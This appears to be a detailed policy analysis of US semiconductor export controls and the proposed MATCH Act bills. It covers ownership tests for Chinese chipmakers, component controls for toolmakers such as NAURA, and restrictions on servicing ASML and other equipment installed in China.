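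The section also leaves out packaging and testing that do not change a chip's technology level. It does not apply to footnote 5 companies, for which the Entity List already requires a license.

### The affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to cover companies like the new one in Tianjin with its affiliates rule, which is now suspended. The rule adds together the direct and indirect holdings of all listed parties, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A company owned 30 percent by SMIC and 25 percent by YMTC would therefore exceed the 50 percent threshold. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes the rule as a response to a loophole that let foreign companies get around export restrictions. The rule also brought BIS into line with the Treasury's sanctions office, which already used a 50 percent test.

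A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but companies can easily arrange their ownership to avoid it. SMIC initially owned 51 percent of the company behind one of its new Beijing factories, and state-backed investors owned the rest. If those investors were not on the list, SMIC could have avoided the rule by selling two percentage points of its stake.

The suspension was part of a trade deal with China. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not extend it again in January 2027, the rule will take effect and the new Tianjin company will face the same restrictions as SMIC. The latest extension was for only two months, which suggests that the US government wants to keep the rule available for trade talks, though BIS does not give this reason.

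### A generator for NAURA

NAURA has been on the Entity List since December 2024, when BIS added a large group of Chinese toolmakers, so the generator needs a license. AMEC, NAURA's main rival in etching, was not in that group, but it cannot buy American parts freely either.

The reason is section 744.23(a)(4), the end-use rule on supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China. The products that trigger its license requirement include most of 3B991, so the rule covers parts for an ordinary furnace as well as parts for an advanced etcher. These products also include components, so supplies to a Chinese company that makes only generators for NAURA would need a license too.

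The supplier also cannot avoid the rule by sending the part through another country. If a Malaysian contractor builds the American generator into a module for NAURA, the supplier still needs a license, even if NAURA assembles the finished etcher outside China.

The rule covers only goods that are both subject to the EAR and on the control list. Common hardware that isn't on the list can go to AMEC but not to NAURA, which is on the Entity List and so needs a license for nearly everything subject to the EAR. A generator made in Germany can go to either company without a US license if its US content is low enough and the buyer has no footnote 5 marking.

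German competition also affects how BIS treats American applications. BIS normally reviews sales to Chinese toolmakers under a presumption of denial, but it reviews them case by case if a foreign product that does not need a license under the section performs the same function. An American company applying to supply AMEC could point to a German generator and argue that a refusal would only send the sale to the German supplier. That argument may not help it supply NAURA, whose Entity List entry has a separate review standard.

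### How the bill defines a covered facility

The production test in the House bill as introduced covers any factory in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, apart from certain existing foreign-owned ones. The Senate's test depends on where the factory's owner is headquartered instead of where the factory is. If SMIC opened a 7 nm factory in Malaysia, only the Senate's production test would cover it.

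Neither Tianjin factory makes advanced-node chips, so the bill would cover them only because SMIC owns them. The House and Senate bills identify SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing section 5949 of a December 2022 defence law, which will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain the three companies' chips. The bills name Huawei and Hua Hong directly, and add every maker or developer of chipmaking equipment that is based in a country of concern or owned by a parent company there.

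For all these companies, the bills cover "any facility", not just chip factories. Huawei's plants for phones, network equipment and car electronics would therefore be covered too. Since "applicable items" include nearly any foreign product that contains a modern chip, a Korean company might have to stop supplying displays for Huawei's phones. The wording supports this reading, though the sponsors may not have intended it, since they present the bills as a measure on chipmaking equipment.

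The ownership language also goes well beyond the affiliates rule's 50 percent. The original U.S. House of Representatives text covers a facility that "is or ever has been" under the ownership or control of one of these companies. SMIC owned most of LFoundry, an Italian chip factory, from 2016 to 2019, so on a literal reading that factory would still be covered. The bill's order on American rules applies only to covered facilities in countries of concern, but its order on exports from uncooperative allies has no such limit, so Commerce might have to stop a Dutch company from shipping a pump to Italy. The Senate sponsors left out "ever has been".

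Both bills still cover facilities "under common ownership or control" with a named company (the Senate bill has "in" instead of "under"), and neither sets a minimum ownership percentage. China's national chip investment fund has held stakes in SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and many smaller companies. The definition therefore covers much of the Chinese chip industry if a shared shareholder is enough, but far less if the shared owner must have control.

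### Joint ventures and research partners

Both bills also extend the definition to subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, and to any entity that has a joint venture, joint research agreement, technology transfer agreement or "other similar type of arrangement" with a covered company.

The clause would make it harder for SMIC to move an advanced project into a partner's factory. It would also affect ordinary customers of Chinese chipmakers. STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, announced in 2024 that Hua Hong would make 40 nm microcontrollers for it in China. If that counts as a collaboration agreement, every STMicroelectronics facility could become a covered facility, including the plant in Shenzhen where it packages chips. The exemption for foreign owners would not help, because in the House bill it applies to the production test, not the ownership test.

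Research agreements raise the same problem. A Chinese university that tests a new etching process with NAURA could lose access to American laboratory equipment for work unrelated to chips. Neither bill sets a minimum size for the partnership or requires it to involve advanced chips.

The clause also contains a cross-reference error in the House bill as introduced. It refers to companies described in "paragraph (10)(B)", but paragraph 10 defines "export", and the list of companies is in paragraph 8.

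### What the amended House bill changes

The substitute before the U.S. House of Representatives makes the ownership test much narrower. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it removes the clause on joint ventures and research partners. It covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only where US end-user or end-use controls restricted them on 1 January 2026. Baumgartner's June version for the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the same definition.

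News reports that describe five companies, such as The Next Web's, are accurate for the Senate bill and for the House bill as introduced. Under the amended House bill, the factory ban covers a Huawei or Hua Hong factory only if it makes advanced-node chips or its owner also makes chipmaking equipment. Huawei would remain on the Entity List, so American suppliers would still need licenses, but the bill would not require other countries to match that restriction at Huawei factories outside the ban.

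SMIC and YMTC meet the 1 January 2026 condition because BIS had already listed them. CXMT was not on the list, so its status is less obvious. The amended bill solves this by citing a January 2025 rule on the checks that chip foundries must make on their customers. That rule also contained the corrected DRAM definition, so the drafters probably cited it to make sure that CXMT counted.

BIS revised part of that rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the revision left chip factories and packaging companies with fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not a restricted AI processor. It does not affect which companies the amended bill covers, because the bill's test uses 1 January as its reference date.

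The fixed date creates a more serious problem when the definition is applied to SMIC's new subsidiaries. Section 5949 includes each company's subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, so the new Tianjin company meets the first half of the definition. But the BIS affiliates rule was under suspension on 1 January 2026. If the new company was not itself on the Entity List and made only older chips, no end-user or end-use control applied to it on that date.

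SMIC's lawyers could argue that the new company is therefore outside the ban. BIS could answer that the factory is a facility "of" SMIC, which was on the list. BIS has the better argument, because the parent company controls the factory and the ownership test is meant to cover older plants too. Still, the bill leaves an opening for the use of new subsidiaries, which its sponsors set out to stop.

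For the two orders and some close variations, the results are roughly these:

| Order | US rules today | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| American furnace for SMIC's listed Tianjin company | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| American furnace for an unlisted SMIC subsidiary making older chips | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Probably presumption of denial |
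| American furnace for a Hua Hong factory making older chips | Generally no license | Policy of denial | Generally no license |
| American generator for NAURA | License needed | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| German generator for NAURA | Generally no US license | Policy of denial, under German or US rules | Presumption of denial under German rules, or a US prohibition |

For NAURA, the main change is in the last row. The company already has trouble buying American parts, and all three versions of the bill would also try to cut off the foreign replacements. The same would apply to AMEC, because every version covers Chinese toolmakers as a class.

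The amended bill omits the word "developer", so a start-up that has designed a scanner but not yet built one might escape for a time. The bill could also fail to cover companies that make only parts. Its definition of covered equipment refers to "semiconductor manufacturing equipment or a component therefor", which suggests that components are separate from equipment. A Chinese generator maker might then not count as a producer of equipment. Section 744.23(a)(4) would continue to restrict its American supplies, but the bill would not clearly require allies to do the same.

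### The parts Chinese toolmakers need

In the Federal Register (2024), BIS described a decades-long Chinese effort to build a chip industry "not reliant on foreign suppliers". It called controls on equipment and its components central to countering China's advanced-chip plans. Even a Chinese company that designs its own etcher can depend on a foreign company for the part that powers the plasma.

The amended House bill tells the agencies to assess six kinds of component, though the words "such as" allow them to consider others:

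| Component | What it does | Some established suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat with electric charge and controls its temperature | Shinko Electric and NGK (Japan) |
| Deep ultraviolet light source | Produces the scanner's light | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML), Gigaphoton (Japan) |
| Radio-frequency generator | Supplies the power that creates and sustains the plasma | Advanced Energy and MKS (United States), Trumpf (Germany) |
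| Impedance matching network | Gets that power into the plasma | Comet (Switzerland), Advanced Energy, MKS |
| Optics | Shape and focus light in scanners and inspection tools | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Lasers | Heat, measure or inspect wafers, among other uses | Coherent (United States), Trumpf |

The matching network is the least familiar item, but an etcher would work badly without one. Engineers normally design a generator to drive a load with an electrical impedance of 50 ohms. A plasma often has a resistance of only a few ohms, and the mismatch sends power back towards the generator. For a simple resistive load, the reflected share is

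((R − 50) / (R + 50))²

where R is the resistance of the load. If R is 5 ohms, the result is (−45 / 55)², or 67 percent. Only a third of the power would reach the plasma, and the rest could damage the generator. The matching network uses adjustable capacitors and coils to make the plasma look like a 50-ohm load. It has to keep adjusting, because the plasma changes whenever the gas, pressure or power changes.

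Pulsed power makes the job harder because an advanced etcher may switch its plasma between power levels thousands of times a second, and the generator and network have to behave the same way on every pulse and every wafer. Pulsed power and a chuck with many temperature zones are among the features that put an etcher in 3B001. A toolmaker that can't get good generators and chucks will struggle to build such an etcher, even if it understands the process well.

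Some evidence suggests that Chinese toolmakers still depend on imports. Hengyunchang, a Shenzhen company that makes these generators, said in its listing prospectus that domestic suppliers had less than 12 percent of China's market for plasma power systems in 2024. The company had an interest in showing investors how much business it could still win. But NAURA and AMEC were already large toolmakers by then, so a low domestic share for such a basic part is plausible.

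NAURA's plants are covered facilities, so they would lose direct access to generators, screws and office computers alike, whether or not the agencies put generators on the equipment list. Listing generators would affect the other buyers in China: parts distributors, independent repair shops, component makers, and factories that need a replacement generator for an older etcher. It would also stop NAURA from obtaining generators through those buyers, which is the best reason to list the part.

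The burden would fall on factories that have no connection with NAURA. The same kind of generator may power an etcher for car chips and one for AI processors. Many generators also power machines that coat glass or make solar panels, so the agencies would have to define the controlled models carefully. The bill's phrase "certain radio frequency power generators" suggests that the drafters knew a careful definition would be needed.

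### Would a company-wide ban stop evasion?

American Compass says China is "actively" exploiting gaps in the equipment controls, but its summary of the case for the bill gives no examples. Better evidence comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that the association had warned that Huawei was building a hidden network of chip factories under other companies' names. BIS did not add SwaySure, SiEn and other companies with reported Huawei ties to the Entity List until December 2024, so those companies had about 16 months after the report to buy equipment.

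In another example, BIS listed two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor, in September 2025 for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC companies in Beijing. This is close to what the sponsors describe. It shows that the present system can catch front companies, but only after they have bought equipment.

A company-wide ban would help with subsidiaries whose owners are public. The new Tianjin factory is openly connected to SMIC, so a supplier would know at once that the ban applied. The ban would help much less with a network like the one the industry association described, because a supplier that does not know Huawei is behind a factory cannot apply the ban to it. The countrywide ban is more useful against such networks.

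The affiliates rule would also cover openly owned subsidiaries, at least where SMIC or another listed company holds half the shares. BIS could reinstate it in January without Congress. The sponsors' best answer is that the administration wrote the rule to prevent evasion and then suspended it for a trade deal, and that an act of Congress would be harder to give up in a negotiation.

The objection is that the ban would mostly stop production unrelated to advanced chips. At the end of 2024, SMIC had capacity for about 948,000 wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents. If 40,000 of its 300 mm wafers each month were advanced, they would count as 90,000 wafers in that measure, because a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area. That is between 9 and 10 percent of the total, and the ban would also cut off supplies for the other 90 percent or so.

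Some supporters would welcome a halt to SMIC's older production. In a release summarised in an April 2026 agency report carried by LatestLY, the House select committee on China complained about Chinese chip subsidies and the growing number of Chinese chips in American infrastructure and defence systems. If the aim is to hold back China's whole chip industry, stopping SMIC's older production is part of the benefit. It is harder to justify by the narrower purpose given in the bills' opening findings, which is to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military.

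The furnace also fits poorly with the sponsors' argument about chokepoints. If an American company cannot sell SMIC a furnace, SMIC can order one from NAURA, which then gets the revenue instead. The ban on parts for toolmakers is meant to prevent this kind of substitution, and it might do so for machines that need foreign generators or chucks, but a basic furnace needs neither.

A company-wide ban therefore makes most sense for items that could help SMIC's advanced lines and that Chinese suppliers cannot easily replace. The bill does not distinguish these items from others at covered facilities. Under the amended House bill, officials could do so through licensing, for example by approving a furnace for an old factory. The other two texts would give them very little discretion to do this.

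The amended bill's treatment of Huawei is harder to defend. The best-known allegation of hidden chip factories concerns Huawei, yet the amendment no longer names it, while keeping the three companies in section 5949. A final text based on the Senate bill would bring back Huawei, Hua Hong and, unless negotiators removed it separately, the clause on research partners. The negotiators could name Huawei's chip factories, including those it secretly controls, without covering its phone plants or every company that has signed an agreement with Hua Hong.

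## Servicing a machine already installed in China

An ASML engineer might be sent to service three machines in China: an immersion scanner at a SMIC factory that makes 7 nm chips, an old dry scanner at SMIC's 200 mm factory in Tianjin, and an NXT:1980i at the unlisted maker of 28 nm car chips. Current US rules generally allow all three jobs if they need no American parts. The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill would prohibit all three, and the amended House bill would require ASML to apply for a license each time.

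### What keeps the machines running

Toolmakers keep full-time staff at large factories to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Much of the routine work on an immersion scanner involves the laser, which makes light by passing an electric discharge through a mixture of neon, argon and fluorine up to 6,000 times a second. At that rate, a laser that runs a third of the time fires about 63 billion pulses a year. Each discharge erodes the electrodes a little, and the chamber lasts for tens of billions of pulses, so a busy scanner needs a new chamber every year or so. The light also slowly degrades the optics, and contamination can leave a haze on them. A Chinese factory might find another supplier for a laser chamber, but ASML's projection lenses come only from Zeiss.

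The scanner's stages, sensors and lens also shift slightly as they warm up and wear, and a speck of dirt under a wafer can bend the wafer enough to spoil the overlay. Engineers print test wafers, measure the errors and enter corrections. Much of this work depends on ASML's software, which also records the faults that engineers use to diagnose a breakdown.

Etchers are simpler, but they use up parts faster because the plasma attacks the chamber as well as the wafer. Factories regularly replace the ring around the wafer, the plate that distributes the gas, and the seals. After opening a chamber, they have to clean it, pump it down and run test wafers before restarting production.

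A factory loses output well before its machines stop for good. The share of time a machine is available is roughly

time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

If a scanner fails after every 200 hours of operation and ASML fixes it in 10, it is available 95 percent of the time. If local staff need 60 hours for the same repair, availability falls to 77 percent and the factory loses almost a fifth of its output.

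Poor calibration would hurt production of advanced chips first. A scanner whose overlay error has grown from 1.6 nm to 3 nm may be useless for 7 nm wiring but still good enough for many layers of a 28 nm chip, so a factory could move it to less demanding work.

### How quickly a factory suffers without support

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all of China's advanced tools would be inoperable within a year, but it gives no names or data. Nobody has tested this on a large Chinese factory. The closest evidence comes from cases where American companies left and others stayed.

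In October 2018, BIS added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM company, to the Entity List. American toolmakers recalled their engineers within days, when the factory had barely begun to make chips. The Financial Times reported a few months later that Jinhua was preparing to halt production.

The October 2022 withdrawal was broader. The new restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October, and that week The Wall Street Journal reported that Lam and KLA were pulling out staff stationed at YMTC. They had paused support for machines already installed there and stopped installing new ones. ASML told its American employees not to serve any customers in China while it studied the rule.

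YMTC's expansion slowed, and that December the research firm TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the 3D NAND market by 2024. Instead, YMTC kept its lines running and later sold a chip with about 270 layers. SMIC's advanced lines lost American support at the same time, but by the following summer SMIC was making a 7 nm processor for Huawei's phones.

So a factory that is still learning to use its machines can fail without the toolmakers' engineers, while an experienced one can carry on. But YMTC and SMIC still had some foreign engineers after the Americans left in 2022, because ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service equipment in China. The bill would remove the Dutch and Japanese engineers too, so 2022 is a poor guide to how well SMIC would cope with its scanners. There are also no public figures on how much output or yield the two companies lost when the Americans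 left.

### What US law forbids today

The rule behind the withdrawal is section 744.6 of the EAR. Its text as of August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires a US person to get a license before shipping or servicing foreign goods that are outside the EAR, if the goods are:

- any item that the person knows a Chinese-owned factory will use to make chips, where the factory makes advanced-node chips;
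- electronics-related equipment, materials, software or technology for a Chinese-owned chip factory, where the person does not know whether it makes advanced-node chips;
- certain of the most restricted tools, whoever has them. For these tools, BIS exempts servicing at a factory that does not make advanced-node chips.

Servicing includes installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. It does not include clerical work such as arranging a shipment. BIS had already explained this limit in guidance that the National Law Review summarised.

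The section covers only goods outside the EAR because other rules cover goods subject to the EAR. Under those rules, Lam needs a license for the spare parts, software and technology used to repair one of its American-made etchers at SMIC's 7 nm factory. Technology includes know-how, so an engineer who explains an unpublished repair procedure to a Chinese technician is exporting technology, even if the engineer brings no parts or equipment.

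Whether an engineer may service a machine in China depends more on the engineer's employer than on the engineer's own nationality. BIS exempts individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or in one of a list of friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, unless a Chinese company owns most of it. An American citizen employed by ASML can therefore work on SMIC's scanner without a personal license. The exemption does not cover companies, so Lam, which is itself a US person, still needs a license for work that the section covers. An American who takes a job with a Chinese repair firm also needs one.

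For a machine at a SMIC factory that makes 7 nm chips, the position today is roughly this:

| Who does the work | US license for the work itself | US license for American parts |
|---|---|---|
| ASML in the Netherlands, with Dutch staff | No | Yes |
| ASML in the Netherlands, with an American employee | No | Yes |
| An American company, on a foreign machine outside the EAR | Yes | Yes |
| An American employed by a Chinese repair firm, on the same machine | Yes | Yes |

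The restrictions in the right-hand column limit ASML more than the usual account of the gap suggests, because its subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in San Diego. ASML may send an engineer to SMIC, but it needs permission from BIS to send a laser chamber from California, even through the Netherlands.

BIS presumes denial for most license applications under section 744.6 that involve Chinese companies. If an unrestricted product performs the same function, BIS decides case by case. It also takes existing contracts into account.

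### General Prohibition 10

A separate rule, General Prohibition 10 in BIS's *General Prohibitions*, can apply to an engineer of any nationality. It forbids anyone to sell, use, move "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. No license exception is available.

If a front company bought a Lam etcher and passed it to SMIC without the required license, the prohibition on servicing would stay with the machine. A Lam engineer, a Dutch contractor and a Chinese repair firm would each break the rule by repairing it if they knew how SMIC had got it.

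BIS reads the word "service" to include repair, although in a list that also contains "transport" and "forward" it could mean only handling goods. In May 2025 BIS told companies to presume that certain Huawei AI chips had been made or supplied in breach of US rules, and CM Trade Law lists servicing and repairing among the activities that would then be violations. A parallel provision with almost the same wording, section 764.2(e), dates back to at least 2011, when it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

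Neither provision helps BIS with most of the scanners in China. ASML shipped them lawfully, so there is no violation for an engineer to know about, and a scanner with little American content may not be subject to the EAR.

The amended House bill nevertheless names both provisions as ways to control servicing, by "clarifying" how they apply. They are attractive because they would cover Dutch and Japanese engineers, whom section 744.6 does not cover. BIS could follow its Huawei guidance and tell companies to presume a violation for certain machines at certain factories. But for a scanner with no history of violations, that would be a new rule, even if BIS called it a clarification.

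### What the Dutch and Japanese governments allow

The Dutch and Japanese systems mainly control goods, software and technology that cross a border. ASML's Dutch licenses for scanners can also cover the scanners' spare parts and software. An engineer's labour generally needs no separate permission. EU law does restrict technical assistance in some cases, chiefly where it would contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

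In practice, the Dutch and Japanese governments have let servicing continue. Van Gerven wrote in April 2026 that the Dutch government, unlike the American one, still allowed servicing and repair in China, and ChinaTalk says the same of Japan. ChinaTalk adds that this includes servicing machines that the toolmakers could no longer sell to the same factory.

Fortune (2024) reported in April 2024, two years before the bill, that the US government was pressing the Netherlands to stop the repairs. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licenses for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of the year. If any did lapse, ASML evidently kept enough permission to continue. In August 2026, the Dutch outlet NU.nl reported that the US government was preparing to press for a near-total ban on both sales and servicing, according to TrendForce's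 *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

### What the bill counts as servicing

All three texts define servicing in the same words. It means any servicing of equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote", and the definition then gives sixteen examples:

| Term in the bill | What it could mean for a scanner |
|---|---|
| Installation | Assembling and aligning a machine, including one the factory has kept in storage |
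| Calibration | Correcting drift in the stages, sensors and lens |
| Repair | Replacing a worn laser chamber |
| Overhauling; refurbishing | Rebuilding an old machine, perhaps for resale |
| Testing; diagnosing; troubleshooting | Printing test wafers, reading error logs and tracing a fault |
| Updating software or firmware | Fixing a bug or adding a better alignment correction |
| Training | Teaching the factory's technicians to do any of these jobs |
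| Field services; technical assistance | Almost any other work or advice |
| Application support engineering; process adjustments | Tuning the exposure for a particular chip |
| Customization | Modifying the machine for one customer |
| Transfer of industry best practices for maintenance | Explaining how other factories schedule cleaning or predict failures |

Because of the word "remote," companies could not avoid the restriction by servicing machines from abroad. An engineer in the Netherlands would be servicing the scanner if they read a log file from SMIC and emailed back a diagnosis, or talked a technician through a repair by phone.

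A toolmaker that expects to lose access to its customers could spend its last months teaching them to manage without it. Because the bill covers training and best practices, the toolmaker would have to stop once the rules took effect. The phrase about best practices is loose and could cover a consultant who has never touched the machine. Section 744.6 excludes published information and the results of fundamental research, but the bill does not. BIS would therefore have to decide whether the bill covers a public conference talk on scanner maintenance.

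Some of the other terms go beyond maintenance. Process adjustments and application support raise the yield of a machine that already works, and they are some of the most valuable help a toolmaker gives a factory struggling to make 7 nm chips.

Spare parts are missing from the list, because the bill treats them as exports.

### A rule for machines and a rule for factories

The bill would restrict servicing through the same two prohibitions it uses for sales. Its definition of countrywide controls includes servicing, so anyone servicing listed equipment in China would need a license, except at certain foreign-owned factories. At a covered facility, the restriction would apply to every "applicable item", including older dry scanners, vacuum pumps and probably air conditioning.

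The order about factories differs between the House and Senate texts. Both House texts direct Commerce to require a license for "all servicing" at covered facilities unless the agencies certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls. If the Netherlands adopted them and Malaysia did not, the order would still apply to Dutch engineers.

The U.S. Senate bill applies country by country and covers items "also subject to the jurisdiction of the allied supplier country". American export law applies to a machine wherever it goes, but Dutch law generally does not. ASML's lawyers could therefore argue that a scanner that left the Netherlands in 2019 is no longer under Dutch jurisdiction, so the order does not cover it. The sponsors plainly meant to include such machines.

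All three texts would require the agencies to ask allies to restrict servicing at covered facilities, but the test of whether an ally has done enough mentions only license requirements for "applicable items". The Netherlands might pass that test by controlling its exports and the servicing of covered equipment, while ASML kept repairing SMIC's dry scanners. The agencies would then struggle to sign the annual certificate, which does mention servicing.

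None of the texts specifies whose servicing needs a license. Read literally, "all servicing" in the House texts includes repairs by SMIC's own technicians. BIS could hardly enforce a license requirement inside a Chinese factory, but it could cite the rule as grounds for adding a Chinese repair company to the Entity List.

### The standard for servicing licenses

The Senate bill and the House bill as introduced would have BIS review applications for servicing licenses under a policy of denial. The amended House bill also requires a license but leaves unclear what standard BIS would use to review applications.

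The MATCH Act's definition of countrywide controls lists "a policy of presumption of denial" for exports separately from "licensing requirements for servicing". The passages on negotiations with allies and on covered facilities also separate the two. However, the annual report must certify that servicing at these facilities requires "a United States or allied license" and that officials review the applications "under the same standard".

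The words could refer to the standard in the preceding paragraph, a presumption of denial for exports to the same factories. That is the more natural reading, but it would mean that the drafters left the presumption out of every clause that creates the servicing rule and put it in a reporting duty instead.

Under the alternative reading, American and allied officials must apply the same standard as each other. This fits the bill's purpose of aligning controls and explains why the drafters moved servicing from the certificate on exports to its own paragraph. It seems the better reading, though BIS could defend either, and a judge is unlikely to settle the matter because court review is limited.

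Tom's Hardware reports that the presumption of denial extends to servicing, spare parts and technical support, which assumes the stricter reading. Under either reading, the presumption does apply to spare parts sent to a covered facility.

The certificate applies only to covered facilities. The amended bill sets no standard for a covered machine in any other Chinese factory, so BIS could use its existing presumption of denial, decide case by case, or approve repairs and refuse upgrades. If the press account of the December negotiations is right, and the final text requires permission to service restricted tools but does not ban the work, BIS's choice may determine what the servicing provisions do in practice.

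### The three visits

The table assumes that ASML uses no American parts and that the bill's controls on Dutch companies have taken effect, either because the Dutch government has adopted them or because Commerce has imposed them.

| Visit | US rules today | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner at SMIC's 7 nm factory | No license for the work | Policy of denial | License needed, standard disputed |
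| Old dry scanner at SMIC's 200 mm factory | No license for the work | Policy of denial | License needed, standard disputed |
| Immersion scanner at the unlisted maker of car chips | No license for the work | Policy of denial | License needed, no standard set |

Both prohibitions apply at the 7 nm factory because the machine is covered equipment and the building is a covered facility. Even if the agencies took the scanner off the list, ASML still could not service it freely, because the factory would remain a covered facility.

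The dry scanner cannot make 7 nm chips and falls under the rule only because SMIC owns it. ASML could keep servicing an identical machine nearby if an unrelated company owned it and the agencies had not listed dry scanners. This is also the case where the gap in the test for allies could matter most.

Only the countrywide rule applies to the maker of car chips. The company has never made an advanced-node chip, and it bought its NXT:1980i lawfully, perhaps with a service contract that runs for years. It would lose support for the machine under the two earlier texts.

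Under the amended bill, the same company might be able to buy a part that ASML could not install without a license. For immersion scanners in 3B993, the guaranteed minimum includes "equipment" but does not mention components. Unless the agencies listed the laser or the optics separately, ASML could ship a spare but might then need a license to send an engineer to fit it, or even to explain by email how to do so.

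### Installed machines and service revenue

ASML does not publish a count of its immersion scanners in China. Shen Bo, who runs its Chinese business, said in late 2023 that the company had nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. That figure probably counts mainly immersion scanners, because a total for all DUV machines should be much higher. The article also reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

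The toolmakers' annual reports give their servicing revenue worldwide:

| Company | Financial year ending | Revenue from servicing and related sales | Also includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | December 2024 | €6.5 billion | Upgrades |
| Lam Research | June 2025 | About $6.9 billion | Spare parts, upgrades, some older machines |
| Applied Materials | October 2025 | More than $6 billion | Spare parts, upgrades |
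| Tokyo Electron | March 2025 | More than ¥500 billion ($3.3 billion) | Spare parts, upgrades, used machines |

None of these reports gives a separate figure for China, but ASML's can be calculated. ASML's machine sales in 2024 were €21.8 billion, of which China accounted for 41 percent, or €8.9 billion. Its total revenue from China was €10.2 billion, so it earned about €1.3 billion there from servicing and upgrades. This is consistent with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ says people usually cite.

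That is less than 5 percent of ASML's sales. ChinaTalk writes that toolmakers earn as much as 25 percent of their income from servicing tools in China. This cannot be right for ASML, because servicing and upgrades for all its customers worldwide came to 23 percent of its sales.

The servicing rule could cost ASML more than the €1.3 billion, because customers are reluctant to buy a machine that its maker may not be allowed to repair. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, but that figure includes the loss of new machine sales.

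### The case for cutting off support

Only a servicing restriction can reduce the number of advanced chips that China's existing scanners make, and supporters of the bill consider it the most valuable part. ChinaTalk agrees that the servicing restriction could have the largest effect of any part of the bill. TrendForce expects maintenance restrictions to have a more lasting impact than a ban on new equipment, because a factory without the original supplier's support could lose efficiency, yield and capacity.

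Supporters also argue that the current rules are unfair to American companies. Lam and KLA gave up this work in 2022 on the assumption that allies would follow, but ASML and Tokyo Electron carried on. Senator Jim Risch, one of the bill's sponsors, says it would close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes", in a statement carried by Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. The complaint is well founded for advanced factories, but less so for the maker of car chips, where American companies can still service many of their own machines.

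Cutting off servicing would hurt most in lithography, because no Chinese company is known to have the lenses, stages and control software of an ASML scanner.

### Local engineers, stockpiles and third-party repair

Most of the people who service these machines in China are Chinese. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers locally and that the industry often uses subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, factories could hire the same engineers, probably at higher pay. The engineers would keep their skills but lose access to ASML's software, its specialists in the Netherlands and its supply of parts.

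ChinaTalk therefore expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour, but a factory can stockpile parts. If it has 40 immersion scanners and each uses one laser chamber a year, 120 chambers would last three years. Chinese buyers will have had more than a year to order parts between the bill's introduction in April 2026 and the earliest likely date for any new rules. A stockpile covers predictable wear, but the factory may still lack a spare when a stage fails or a lens is damaged. It could then strip one scanner to repair others. If it gave up four of its 40 machines this way, it would keep running with a tenth less capacity.

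Other suppliers would fill some of the gaps. ChinaTalk names RSLaser, a Beijing company that could replace some laser parts, and describes unauthorised vendors who sell parts made from leaked designs. It also questions whether the bill clearly stops Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers themselves. The bill does stop deliveries to a covered facility, at least once the rules are in force, because all three texts restrict "all applicable items", but the doubt is reasonable for an unlisted factory.

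TrendForce thinks third-party firms would struggle with precision components, proprietary software and process settings. That seems right for recent immersion scanners but much less so for old dry ones, because used machines and parts are traded worldwide. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2024 that parts for older ASML scanners were still reaching Russia through intermediaries, despite sanctions. SMIC's dry scanner in Tianjin would probably keep running for years, so the factory rule would cost ASML some revenue there and have little other effect.

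A slow decline in 7 nm output is therefore more likely than a collapse. The rate of decline would depend on how many spare parts Chinese factories have already bought, which they have strong reasons not to disclose.

### Safety, oversight and Chinese law

Chipmaking tools use high voltages and dangerous gases, including fluorine in the lasers and, in some deposition tools, silane, which can ignite on contact with air. None of the three texts makes an exception for safety. If ASML or Tokyo Electron discovered a fault that could injure workers, a warning with instructions for fixing it would probably count as technical assistance. Under the amended House bill, BIS could license that assistance, but a policy of denial would make a license difficult to get. An exception for safety notices and emergency repairs would take almost nothing away from the sponsors' aims.

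A cut-off would also keep the toolmakers' staff out of the factories, and BIS relies on them to notice if a factory moves a machine without permission. If ASML's engineers could no longer visit the maker of car chips, nobody outside China would know whether its scanner was still there. The amended bill would let BIS keep this check by approving routine maintenance at such factories on condition that ASML reports any move.

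Critics cited by IO+ fear that a freeze on maintenance would push Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy their scanners. They could do that now, but a company that dismantles an ASML machine risks losing ASML's help with its others. Without that help, a broken scanner would be more useful to take apart and study. Copying one would still be very hard, because chipmakers can't learn how Zeiss polishes a lens by examining the parts.

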